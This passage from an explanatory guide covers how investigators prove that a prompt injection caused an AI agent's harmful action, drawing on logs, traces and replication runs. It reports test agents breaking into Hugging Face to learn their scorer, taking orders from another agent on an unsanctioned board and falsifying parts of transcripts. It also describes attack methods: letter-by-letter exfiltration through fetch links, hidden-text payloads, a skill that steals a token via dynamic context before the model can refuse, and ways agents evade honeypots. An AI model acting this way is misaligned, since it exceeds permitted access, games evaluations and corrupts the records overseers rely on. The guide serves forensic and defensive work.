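- the complete response as the server sent it, before a browser processes it
- the headers of both the request and the response, including any redirects
- the scripts the page loads, and the server rules that decide who gets which version
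- the time, with the time zone and any known error in the server's clock.

The investigator should then compute a hash of each file, a short string that changes if any byte of the file changes. The hash can later show that nobody has altered the copy, but not that the copy came from the site. Sending the hash to an independent party the same day also establishes that the copy existed by then.

### When the log contains the stolen data

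Some logs are evidence of much more than a visit. Willison explains that Claude's fetch tool could open an address only if the user had typed it or Claude's search tool had returned it. This prevented a hostile page from getting Claude to write the user's secrets into a new address and open it. But the tool also accepted links from pages it had already fetched, and Paul used this exception in his attack.

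Paul's page told AI assistants that they had to authenticate by giving the user's name. It said the limits of their fetch tool meant they had to reach the user's profile one letter at a time. Each page had links for the next letter, and the server generated new pages as Claude followed them. White Cloud Security lists the requests in the access log, which run from /a, /ay and /ayu through /ayush to /ayush-paul. Paul obtained his own name, employer and home city this way. The fetch tool could only read pages, not post data, but dyb points out in *The Read-Only Lie* that the path of a read request carries information outwards.

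A search crawler would not leave this pattern. A crawler that follows every link would request thousands of addresses, and one that picked links at random would spell "ayush" about once in 12 million attempts. The name was not on the page, so the visitor must have got it from elsewhere. The visitor also followed an unusual procedure that only the page described. The log therefore supports ingestion and causation as well as retrieval, and it shows that the model involved had access to the user's details. It is also direct evidence of effect, because the data arrived at the server that wrote the log.

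However, a person who knew the name could have typed the same addresses, and here the server, log and name were all the researcher's own. The demonstration is credible because Anthropic confirmed the problem, according to dyb, and stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. A log from a stranger's server would need similar support from the agent's side.

A log also can't show how willing the agent was to obey. An agent whose system prompt tells it to obey web pages and an agent without that prompt could leave identical lines in the log if both obeyed. Tencent's *Why AI Agent's Memory Becomes Attacker's Data Goldmine* (2026) describes an attack with the same kind of letter-by-letter links, but the test agent's system prompt told it to "follow any instructions on the page". Although Tencent says that system prompts often contain such instructions, the experiment only shows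 what an agent does when it has been given them. An agent without that prompt might have refused.

In other attacks, one server holds the payload and another collects the data. Willison describes a demonstration against Google's coding tool Antigravity in which a web page contained instructions in type one pixel high. The agent was to put cloud keys into a URL at webhook.site, a service that records incoming requests. Its log would show that the keys arrived, but not which page the instructions came from. Willison also describes an attack on Salesforce's agents that put customer data into the URL of an image. A browser typically requests an image when it displays the agent's answer, so the log may show an ordinary browser and the reader's IP address.

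In the invented case, the secrets were sent in the body of a request, which access logs don't usually keep, and the "diagnostics" server probably belongs to the attacker. The colleague will have to rely on her own company's outbound network logs for evidence of that request.

### Honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy that someone sets up to see who attacks it and how. Honeypots for AI agents work like the bot-detecting pages in the web scans. The operator plants an instruction and watches for a visitor that carries it out.

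In 2024, Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do in practice, built an early honeypot for detecting AI agents, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe. Palisade started from Cowrie, a popular program that imitates a server with a remote login. Its researchers added hidden instructions to the text that every visitor receives, asking for a command that an attacker would otherwise have no reason to run. Conventional scripts don't process natural language, and people are unlikely to obey a strange order in a server's output. Because a person might still play along, the researchers also measured how fast each visitor replied. A language model answers much faster than a person types.

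By early 2026 the honeypot had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts. Palisade classed 14 of them, about one in 1.5 million, as potential agents, and three passed both tests. Mittelsteadt and colleagues conclude that hacking agents exist but were not yet a significant force. They may be right, but these figures are not enough to show it, because a single honeypot attracts mostly automated scans for easy targets, and someone with a capable agent has little reason to send it there. Palisade's method also misses agents that ignore the instruction and attacks in which a person directs the AI.

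Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest several more ways to recognise an agent. A honeypot can include special characters that a model reads differently from a person, or present more text than a person could read in the time available. Its operator can study how the visitor explores the system and adapts when a command fails. Pauses at important decisions may mean that a human is approving each step. They recommend combining several signals, since few researchers have tested any of them against advanced agents that try to avoid detection, which can, for example, slow down their replies to seem human. Attackers who recognise a honeypot can also feed it false evidence, and they cite a case in which attackers did this to get security companies' own domains blocked.

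Honeypot operators can treat any contact with a fake server inside a company's network as suspicious, because the server has no legitimate users. Search crawlers and link previews visit public web pages all the time, so a visit to a public decoy page is not suspicious in itself. The page can test for agents by telling them to open a canary address, but if the address is an ordinary link, a crawler may open it without interpreting the instruction. A better instruction requires the visitor to work something out, such as the number of words in the page's title, and add it to the end of the address. If the server also puts a different code in each response, the code in a correct request identifies which copy of the page the visitor read.

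## The agent's execution trace

A server log doesn't record what happens to a page after the server sends it. Only the agent's execution trace can show what happened next, and a good trace covers placement, retrieval and ingestion in one record. Many companies don't keep one. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney describe how Datadog, which sells monitoring software, began monitoring its own agents. They found that application logs may contain an agent's final request to another service without the prompt, page or tool result that led to it. In the invented case, such a log would contain the upload but nothing about the documentation page.

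### What a trace has to contain

To support the claim, a trace needs:

- the exact versions of the model and the harness, and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, because nobody can repeat the run without them
- the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request in full, because any of them may have contained the harmful order
- every tool call with all its arguments, which include the address of the page and the destination of the upload
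- every tool's raw result, plus the text that the harness gave the model, if the two differ
- every approval, and whether a person or an automatic rule gave it
- the return value of each action, such as a program's exit code, which helps show whether the action ran
- a time for each step, so that the investigator can match it to the server's log and the proxy's
- a hash of each stored page and result, so that later changes to the copy are detectable.

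A harness may shorten or summarise a page before passing it to the model, so the tool's raw result can differ from the model's input. If the trace has only the raw result, the investigator has to guess what the model received. If it has only the model's input, she can't tell whether an odd sentence came from the website or the harness.

### Reading the trace of the invented case

Suppose that the web shop's harness logged everything, and that its fetch tool converts a page to plain text and passes all of it to the main model. The trace might look like this:

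| Time | What the harness recorded | What the entry shows |
|---|---|---|
| 14:01:12 | Versions, settings, system prompt, tool list | The set-up that a replication has to copy |
| 14:01:12 | The developer's request to fix the build error | The developer did not ask for an upload |
| 14:01:20 | Shell call that runs the build, and an error naming the library | Why the agent looked for documentation |
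| 14:02:03 | Fetch call with the address of the page | The model asked for the page |
| 14:02:04 | Fetch result: status 200, 18,750 bytes, a stored copy and its hash | **Proves placement and retrieval** |
| 14:02:05 | Full input of the next model request, including the white paragraph | **Proves ingestion** |
| 14:02:09 | Shell call that posts the secrets file to the "diagnostics" address | **Only suggests causation** |
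| 14:02:09 | Automatic approval under a rule that allows web requests | Nobody reviewed the call |
| 14:02:10 | Shell result: exit code 0 and the reply "received" | Suggests effect |
| 14:02:16 | Change to one line of the configuration file | The agent went back to its task |
| 14:02:40 | Closing message that the build works | The agent did not mention the upload |

The result at 14:02:04 proves retrieval because it includes the page itself. The fetch call one second earlier isn't enough, since the harness could have refused it or the site could have been down. With a matching line in the site's own log, the colleague doesn't have to rely on the trace alone.

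The entry at 14:02:05 is the evidence of ingestion because it contains the text the harness sent to the model. Without it, the colleague would have to assume that the page reached the model unchanged.

The upload call is very suspicious, because it came four seconds after the model received the paragraph and went to the address in it. But even if that address occurs nowhere else in the context, the agent might have been following an instruction in a repository setup note to send its environment file to whatever diagnostics server the library recommends. In that case, the page supplied only the address, and the instruction to upload the file came from the repository. The investigator can look for such a note in the earlier entries, but only control runs can show how the agent behaves without the paragraph.

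The proxy log is better evidence than the shell result that the secrets left. The word "received" in the shell result came from the attacker's server, which could have written anything. An exit code of 0 means only that the program finished without reporting a fault, and curl, a common program for sending web requests, normally returns 0 even when a server answers with an error page.

### Instructions that never reached the model

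In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested a set of agents that he runs at home and found that retrieval and ingestion did not always coincide. On 15 September 2026, he briefly published a fake council page about bin collections, with six instructions for any AI assistant that read it. He put them in an HTML comment (a note in the page's source that browsers don't display), a block hidden by the page's styling, white text on a white background, an image's description, a one-pixel element, and a visible note addressed to AI assistants. The instructions were to write a file, run a command, create a task, email his configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and say that the £52 subscription was free.

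Saxton's software extracted the page's text before any model received it. It kept the text between the page's tags, hidden or not, and dropped comments and image descriptions. Two of the six instructions therefore never reached a model, although the server had sent all six. An investigator who found the comment's instruction in the page's source could easily have blamed it for the agent's behavior, and the server's log would have seemed to support her.

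The other four instructions reached the models but had no effect. Saxton asked about the bins from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. Each answer gave the correct price and collection days and listed the four instructions as untrusted text. He then checked for new files, tasks, sent mail and extra agents, and found none.

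His system also has a safeguard outside the model that blocks an agent from writing, sending or running anything after it has read a web page. The safeguard never blocked anything, so no agent had tried to obey and been stopped. An investigator can tell an agent that was stopped from one that never tried only if the trace records refused calls as well as completed ones.

This was one page on one person's system, and Saxton expects that different wording could get through. It still shows that each instruction on a page needs separate proof that the agent ingested it. His extractor would have kept the white paragraph in the invented case but dropped the same sentence in an HTML comment.

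### Commands that ran without the model

A harmful command can also run before the model has received anything. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) examined Clawsights, a skill for Claude Code that its makers presented as a usage leaderboard. Its instructions told the agent to get the user's access token for GitHub, a code-hosting site, and upload it with a usage report.

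The researchers changed the upload address to one they controlled and ran the skill with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The model identified the theft and refused.

The researchers then wrote their own version, which used a Claude Code feature called dynamic context. A skill's author can mark a shell command in the text, and the harness runs the command and replaces it with the output before the model receives the skill. The feature is meant for things like inserting a list of recent code changes. The researchers used it to fetch the token and upload it before the model could refuse.

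From a trace of only the model's inputs and outputs, an investigator would probably conclude that the attack had failed. The trace would contain the skill's text with the commands already replaced, no tool call for the upload, and a refusal. To find the theft, she would need the harness's record of the commands it ran on its own, or the computer's record of which programs started. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes how project code can run even earlier, after a developer has trusted a project but before the first request.

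The Clawsights skill that Datadog found in the wild had no dynamic commands. The original analysis shows that the researchers added them. Levine and colleagues, also writing for Datadog, describe the commands as part of the wild skill, so their readers may think that a real attacker used this method.

### What standards and products record

Few organisations will have a trace as complete as the one above unless someone set it up in advance. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that programs export for monitoring. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which still has the status "Development", defines fields for most of what an investigator needs, but advises against capturing instructions, inputs or outputs by default because they are often large and sensitive. That concern is reasonable, because if the agent in the invented case had printed the secrets file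 on the screen, a full trace would hold another copy of the keys.

Claude Code can export its activity through OpenTelemetry, and Anthropic's monitoring guide explains what it includes. The table compares the two.

| Part of the trace | OpenTelemetry's conventions | Claude Code's export |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | Expected when available | On every model request |
| User's request | Opt-in | Length by default, text if someone turns it on |
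| System prompt | Opt-in | Optional |
| Tool-call arguments | Opt-in | Optional, with long values cut at 512 characters |
| Tool results | Opt-in | Optional, and for web fetches only since version 2.1.283 |
| Full model input | Opt-in | Optional, and cut at 60 KB unless Claude Code writes it to a file |
| Approvals | No field in the tool-call record | Recorded, with the source of the decision |

OpenTelemetry's tool-call record has no field for a hash either. The conventions recommend that production systems store the content elsewhere and put a reference in the trace. That works for an investigation if the content is kept at least as long as the trace.

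If the web shop had turned on Claude Code's event export with its default settings, the colleague would have seen that a web fetch succeeded, that a shell command succeeded soon afterwards, and whether a person or a rule had allowed each one. She would not have seen the page's address, its text or the command. To see the command, she would have needed the tool details setting, which adds shortened arguments and the full text of shell commands.

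Claude Code can record the output of web fetches, but it omits the output when a fetch fails or when it has moved the fetch to the background. The recorded output may also be a smaller model's answer instead of the page, because the fetch tool normally returns such an answer.

The best evidence that the model received the attacker's instructions is the full body of each request sent to it. Claude Code can put this body in the log, cut at 60 KB by default, or write all of it to a file. A coding session can easily exceed 60 KB, and because new tool results go at the end of the conversation, the cut may remove the page that the investigator is looking for.

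### Gaps in audit logs

Companies without an execution trace sometimes turn to an audit log, a list of who did what and when. These logs often have too little detail to show that the agent read the attacker's instructions. For example, Anthropic's exported audit logs cover the past 180 days and identify chats by number, without their titles or contents. An owner of the account has to export the contents separately.

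An audit log may also omit the event. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was trying to trigger entries in the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's documents. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that when a user asked for a summary of a file, the log normally showed that Copilot had accessed it. If the user also asked Copilot not to link to the file, Copilot still gave the summary, but the log showed no access. heise online's *AI assistant* instead describes an empty log entry.

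Korman reported this to Microsoft, which told him it would release a full fix on 17 August. He says Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but did not give it a CVE, the public reference number for a security flaw, and had no plans to tell customers. He later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* repeats the rating and fix date, but marks both as reported.

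An investigator therefore can't treat a missing entry from before the fix as proof that Copilot didn't access a file. The wording of a request was enough to change the log. Korman typed his requests himself, but a planted instruction to leave out the link might have had the same effect. A log that depends on how the model phrases its answer is weak evidence of who influenced the model.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, failed to log some changes to the agents themselves. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that, in tests from late August 2025, four kinds of change produced no log entries, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off the recording of its conversations, shared it with more people or published a new version, all without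 leaving a log entry. Microsoft fixed all four gaps by early October, but in later tests two of the changes were again logged only some of the time or not at all. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it could not reproduce the problem. If a change wasn't logged, the agent an investigator tests today may be set up differently from the one that caused the harm.

Some companies are filling the gaps. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces transcripts of each session's prompts, responses and tool activity, stored on Anthropic's servers. The service is in beta for enterprise customers and doesn't cover Claude Code on the web or sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can also export Anthropic's record of whether the user approved each action, rejected it, or had already permitted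 it.

### The model's own account

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the reasoning in the invented case included "the page says I have to upload the secrets file for diagnostics", it would be useful evidence because the model would have written it before the upload, with the page in its context, and before anybody had asked a leading question. It would also be good evidence of ingestion if the sentence contained details that occur only in the white paragraph.

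The agent's reasoning would not settle what caused an action, because it is text that the model generates, not a direct record of how the action was chosen. It can omit something that influenced the model or include a reason that made no difference. The page may therefore have influenced the agent even if the reasoning never mentions it. The same is true if the reasoning states an intention to ignore the page, since some models in Khodayari and colleagues' test obeyed injections that they had pointed out.

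The log may not include the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code's record of the model's responses contains only the visible text, and the exported request bodies omit the reasoning from earlier turns.

Explanations that a model gives afterwards are even weaker evidence. After the commands in Datadog's version of the skill had run, Opus 4.6 wrote, "I'm not going to execute this skill". That may well have been accurate about what the model would do next, but it would be wrong as a report of what had happened. When the researchers pointed out that the commands had already run, the model acknowledged it and praised the attack. It had learned about the theft from the researchers, so its acknowledgement added no evidence. This is a single case, but it shows that a model's agreement with an investigator may only repeat what the investigator told it.

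The same would happen if the colleague asked her agent, "Did the documentation page tell you to send the secrets?" In the original session, the model could produce a plausible yes from the page and the question in its context. In a new session, it would have no record of the event and could only guess. Questioning the agent in the original session is also risky, because the payload is still in the context and the tools still work. She should copy the trace and disconnect the tools first, then treat any answer as a suggestion about where to look.

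If one model resists an attack, that also doesn't show that another would. In Datadog Security Labs' later tests with Opus 4.7, Claude Code consistently ran a modified copy of the Clawsights skill without identifying the theft, though Datadog warns against treating this as a fixed property of the model. Without the exact model version in the trace, an investigator might test the wrong model and conclude that the agent would have refused.

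### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Agents can also make a trace unreliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation group METR, found that agents in one incident had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined.

A coding agent often runs under the developer's account, so its shell can change any file the developer can, unless a sandbox prevents it. If the log is one of those files, then a payload, a malicious build script or the agent itself could alter it. Even an accurate log would then be hard to defend to someone who doubted it.

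The harness should therefore send each entry to a separate machine as soon as the step happens. That machine should accept new entries but refuse changes to old ones, and the agent should have no password for it. An attacker who took over the developer's computer could then stop the log or add false entries, but could not change entries already stored there.

Hashes can make changes to the trace easier to detect. If each entry includes the hash of the previous one, altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole file can recalculate the chain, so the latest hash also has to be stored somewhere else at regular intervals.

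In Claude Code, a log can easily lose this protection. Company-wide settings can fix where the exported records go, and a project's own settings files can't redirect them. But according to Anthropic, a project can still turn off a type of record unless the company's settings or the developer's launch settings also fix that choice. A hostile repository could use this to stop the logging before the attack. Claude Code can also write complete model inputs to files, but until something copies them elsewhere, they stay on a disk the agent may be able to reach.

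Storing the log on a separate machine protects it only after the harness has written it. If the harness recorded an error message as the content of a web page, the stored copy would contain the same mistake. An investigator therefore still needs records from systems that neither the agent nor its harness controls. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes an identifier to the shell commands it starts. Programs that support the identifier can include it in their own records, which links a process to the tool call that launched it.

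## Records from the affected systems

In the invented trace, the only sign that the upload arrived is the word "received", which the attacker's server sent. To find out whether the secrets left and whether anybody used them, the colleague needs victim telemetry, in this case records from the laptop, the company's network, the cloud provider and the payment company. Most of these records don't mention an agent, so she also has to connect them to the trace.

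### What each record shows

Security software on a computer can log every program that starts, with its command line, start time, user account and the program that launched it (its parent). An entry proves that the program ran, but not that it succeeded. File logs are less complete. Many products record when a program creates, changes or deletes a file but skip most reads, because programs read files constantly. Such a log could show that an agent deleted a database but miss that it opened a secrets file.

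Before a program can contact a server by name, something has to look up the server's network address in the domain name system (DNS). A DNS log shows the lookup but not whether a connection followed. The lookup can also carry stolen data, because an attacker who runs the DNS server for a domain receives any text added in front of the domain name in a lookup. On a network with a proxy, the proxy usually makes the lookup, so the DNS log may contain the proxy's address instead of the laptop's.

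Logs of outbound traffic record each connection, its destination and how many bytes travelled each way. Most programs encrypt their traffic, and a proxy that doesn't decrypt it can log little more than the server's name and the byte totals. The web shop's proxy decrypts traffic and searches it for text in the format of known keys, which is how the colleague knew what the laptop had sent.

Cloud providers and code-hosting sites keep audit logs of what their customers' accounts do. An entry normally lists the operation, the credential, the caller's network address and the result, which is easy to overlook. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of their commands contained "DryRun=True", a setting for simulating an action without doing it (Fortune, 2026). Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed,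 so counting each one as an effect would have greatly exaggerated the damage.

Repository logs can also show how far an action got. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge the change. The proposal set off an automatic workflow, but the change never reached a release.

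A payment company's records include the amount, the recipient and the status. The status matters because an authorised payment only reserves the money and may lapse before the money moves. On a public blockchain, anyone can see that one wallet paid another, how much and roughly when. The ledger does not show who controls the wallets or why the sender paid, so the payments to the wallet in Zscaler's case prove little.

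### Joining the records to the trace

The colleague now has to show that entries in several logs describe the same events, and she starts by comparing the logs' clocks. The harness sends its requests to the model through the company's proxy, so each request is in both the trace and the proxy log. Every request appears 38 seconds later in the proxy log, so the proxy's clock is 38 seconds ahead. If she had compared only one pair of entries, she might have matched two different requests. The cloud provider's log uses UTC, which is an hour behind the shop's local time. If she forgot to convert it, she would think somebody had used the stolen key 18 minutes after the upload, when the real gap was 78 minutes.

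| Record | Time as logged | Time on the trace's clock | Entry | What connects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy log | 14:02:41 | 14:02:03 | Request for the documentation page, with a reply of 18,750 bytes | Page address and byte count |
| Laptop's process log | 14:02:09 | 14:02:09 | A shell starts curl, and the shell's parent is the harness | Command line and process parentage |
| Laptop's network log | 14:02:09 | 14:02:09 | curl connects to the proxy from port 51834 | Process ID and start time |
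| Proxy log | 14:02:47 | 14:02:09 | Upload of 403 bytes to the "diagnostics" address from port 51834 | Port number and destination |
| Cloud audit log | 14:20:31 | 15:20:31 | Someone at an unknown network address lists the shop's stored files | ID of the access key |

The command line in the process log has to match the command in the trace, because process parentage alone can't show that a tool call carried out the theft. The harness also launches hooks, so a theft by a hook could have the same parent processes. If the harness passed an identifier to the shell and the laptop's software recorded it, the match is stronger. The investigator should also compare start times, because computers reuse process IDs.

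The port number links the process to the proxy's entry, because each connection from the laptop uses a numbered port and two programs can't normally use the same one to reach the proxy at the same moment. Without the port number, the colleague would know that curl was running when the secrets left the laptop, but another program could have sent them.

The upload was 403 bytes, nine fewer than the 412-byte secrets file. The file has nine line breaks, and curl's ordinary option for posting a file as data removes them, which would explain the difference. Without an explanation, the investigator would have to consider whether curl had sent a different file.

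Many services give each request a unique ID, record it in their own log and return it with the reply. If the agent had called the cloud service itself, the same ID might appear in both the shell result and the provider's audit log, and the match would be almost indisputable. The colleague can't match IDs for requests to the attacker's server, because they can't get its log.

The last row of the table is the weakest evidence. A cloud access key has a secret part and an ID that isn't secret. The provider logs the ID, so the entry proves that somebody used the key, but they may not have got it from the upload. She should check whether a stranger had used the key before 14:02, and whether there are copies of it on a build server or another laptop. If the shop had put a fake key, called a canary key, in this file and nowhere else, any attempt to use it would be better evidence, because it would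 show that somebody had obtained the file's contents.

### When an agent looks like its user

Suppose the white paragraph had told the agent to use the developer's saved login to delete a private repository. The code-hosting site would have logged a deletion by the developer's account, from the company's usual network address, during working hours. That log would be accurate, but an investigator who had nothing else would reasonably ask the developer why she deleted the repository. The laptop's process log would be more useful because it would show that the harness started the program that sent the request.

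PacketSafari (2026), a vendor's guide to the network evidence from attacks like the one on Hugging Face, recommends asking where someone used a credential, from which origin, and what it unlocked. Those questions work well when a thief uses a stolen key from somewhere else, but are less useful when an agent runs on its user's own machine, since the agent and the user then have the same origin.

Shared credentials also make it hard to tell one agent from another. Until early July 2026, many of OpenAI's research agents used a single login for the internal server that supplied their software packages, so the login did not show which agent had made a request. A company can avoid this by giving each agent its own account and each session a short-lived credential, whose ID then appears in the log. Someone who steals the credential would still look like the agent until it expires.

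### What a missing record proves

Cloud services commonly log changes to an account by default but log reads of stored files only if the account holder turns that on. With that setting off, somebody could have used the stolen key to download every customer invoice without leaving an entry in the cloud audit log. Even if the colleague had found no use of the key in the log, the attacker might still have tried it.

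She can check by reading a harmless file with a test key and waiting to see whether a log entry appears. She must also confirm that logging was on at the time of the leak, covered the same storage, and has kept its entries since then. If so, an empty log is good evidence that nobody read the files with the leaked key.

Published findings of "no evidence" also need to be checked against how complete the logs were. OpenAI's report describes how its agents replaced a trusted software image in a cache with one they controlled. The company found no evidence that anything later downloaded or ran the substitute, but that finding is much less reassuring if the cache logged only some downloads.

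Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, and that its published packages and container images were "verified clean". The second finding is stronger if verifying meant comparing the packages and images with known good copies, because that check doesn't depend on whether a log recorded the change.

### Who was behind the Hugging Face intrusion

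In the invented case, one company can collect most of the records. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the records belonged to several companies, and for some days none of them knew they were looking at the same event.

Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July described an intrusion run "end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", with more than 17,000 recorded events and thousands of actions from a large number of short-lived sandboxes. This was good evidence of automation, and Hugging Face thought the software looked like a harness for security research. The company did not know which model was involved, and suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an openly available model with no restrictions. In fact, OpenAI had been running the agents in its own tests with reduced safeguards. Most used an unreleased research model, and some used GPT-5.6 Sol.

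OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July.) On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual requests in the company's research systems, but nothing in the alert linked them to Hugging Face.

The connection emerged the next day, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, which the report calls Organization 1. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of an intrusion into its own systems. Its investigators had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server.

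In Willison's account, OpenAI realised the incidents were the same when it learned that the credentials had already been revoked. OpenAI's report more cautiously treats the credentials as making a connection possible, and the hostname and the account as further support. That caution is sensible, because the agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where an unrelated attacker could have found them too. The login for the Organization 1 account had also been public. The hostname is stronger evidence, since an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to involve OpenAI's internal package server. Together, the three matches make a coincidence very unlikely.

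Neither company could have established this alone. Hugging Face had records of the commands and their effects on its own machines, but could not tell who had started the agents. OpenAI could identify the models and the test they were taking, but needed Hugging Face to confirm that the credentials matched those from the break-in. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes OpenAI's 21 July announcement as supplying the part that Hugging Face couldn't.

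The record of what happened inside Hugging Face came partly from outside the company. While responding to the attack, its staff recovered some of the agents' logs from an external sandbox that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), explains how they matched those logs with records from their own servers to produce a timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company on the difficulty of this work, which involved thousands of weak signals in several systems and a successful path hidden among the failures.

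Hugging Face used AI to analyse the logs. Commercial models refused because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to read the transcripts at OpenAI and call those agents "often-unreliable", so a person should check the entries that a conclusion depends on.

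The two investigations disagreed about the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The transcripts are the better evidence of motive because a command that copies a file looks the same whatever the reason for it, although agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts.

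HiddenLayer, a security company, reconstructed part of the campaign without access to either company's systems. Its *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes two public repositories in which the agents had stored tools and stolen data. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of the 544 objects, with upload times spanning eight hours and 36 minutes. One held a temporary cloud credential that was issued at 18:01:45 on 11 July and uploaded by the agents two to three hours later. These times establish, without a server log, that the agents must have stolen the credential between them. HiddenLayer found nothing about how the agents first broke in, but warns that this doesn't mean the published account is wrong. Its files covered less than a tenth of the campaign, and it acknowledges that studying them could not independently prove where they came from.

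### Instructions from other agents

The agents attacked Hugging Face to raise their own test scores, so no outsider planted instructions for them, but they did act on instructions they read in a shared store. This was an unsanctioned message board used by about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent posted hundreds of assignments there, roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Agents that accepted its assignments often handed parts of them to others. Of 30 agent runs that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work from this agent, directly or through others.

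An investigator with only one of those traces could easily mistake this for indirect prompt injection. They could establish retrieval, ingestion and perhaps even causation, but not placement, because no attacker wrote the message.

The web shop could have the same problem if its agents shared a notes file and one of them wrote the instruction to upload the secrets. The colleague would need the file's change history to see which account wrote it, and that agent's trace to see why. An attacker might still be the source, since a hostile page could have led that agent to write the instruction.

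### Code that the agents left in public

In September 2026, more evidence of the Hugging Face attack turned up on the open web. Three engineers from the start-up Parse and five other researchers found that the agents had left fragments of code in almost a million public short links (Swarm traces, *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*). Over two weeks, the researchers collected the links and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from the fragments.

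The researchers attributed the links by their contents. The first script they decoded scanned Hugging Face's internal network, and another set of links referred to OpenAI's package server. Hugging Face provided stronger evidence by confirming that the payloads matched ones from its own investigation. It had not known about this list of links, which had stayed online for more than two months. OpenAI had not yet reviewed the study when reporters asked, but a spokesperson said the activity was consistent with what it was investigating, according to DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*.

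The payloads are good evidence of what the agents intended but much weaker evidence of effect, because a script can sit in a link without running, or run and fail. The study describes them as scripts that the agents "tried to run", and DT Next notes that it is unclear whether several of the attempts succeeded. The figure of 80,000 is not a count of separate attacks, since agents often retried or rewrote the same step.

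Some of the study's headings go further than code alone can support. One says that agents "accessed and searched" Hugging Face's Slack, the staff's messaging service, but a script that searches Slack shows only that an agent intended to do so. OpenAI's report separately confirms that agents got into Hugging Face's messaging platform, so the access is well supported. The script still can't show what the search returned.

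Better evidence supports OpenAI's finding that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines that process datasets. Code on the compromised workers sent back details such as each machine's identity and running processes, which it could not have done without running.

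## Controlled replication

The laptop's logs and the proxy log confirm that the agent uploaded the secrets, and the trace confirms that the white paragraph was in the model's context at the time. The agent might still have uploaded them without the paragraph. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about models that may be acting against their developers' intentions, similarly argues that a bad action alone doesn't reveal its cause, and that when researchers have looked further into worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations.

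An investigator can test the effect of the attacker's instructions by giving the agent the same task many times, with the instructions on the page in some runs and absent in the others.

### Setting up the runs

She would need to take these steps:

1. Put the saved copy of the documentation page on a test server and redirect requests for the real address to it, so that the agent receives the same bytes and headers as on the day.
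2. Restore everything else: the model version and its settings, the harness, the system prompt, the tools, the developer's request and the repository as it was before the run. Any notes that the harness loads from earlier sessions belong here too.
3. Replace the secrets with fake ones in the same format, set up a stand-in for the "diagnostics" server, and block all other outgoing traffic.
4. Make a control page by deleting the white paragraph and changing nothing else.
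5. Write down how many runs there will be and what will count as a success.
6. Do the runs in random order, each in a fresh copy of the environment, and keep every result, including the runs that crash.

The random order protects the comparison from changes in the vendor's service. If the investigator did all the payload runs on Monday and all the control runs on Tuesday, an update on Monday night could produce a difference unrelated to the page. The fresh copies protect against files that an agent may leave behind and that would affect the next run.

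She should test the isolation before the first run, because even an AI company can get it wrong. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that a mistake gave Anthropic's models access to the open internet during cybersecurity tests, in which they hacked into the systems of three companies. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in test sessions that its first review had missed. A simple check is to try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. If the build normally downloads packages, she has to supply them locally, or the agent may never get to the error message that led it to the page.

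She also has to decide where each run starts. Starting from the developer's request tests the whole sequence of events, but the agent has to find the page by itself, and in some runs it may not. She can instead load the recorded context up to 14:02:05 and let the model continue from there. This uses less compute and ensures that the paragraph reaches the model, so it is the better test of causation. However, it may not reproduce the original situation exactly, because some logs leave out the model's earlier reasoning.

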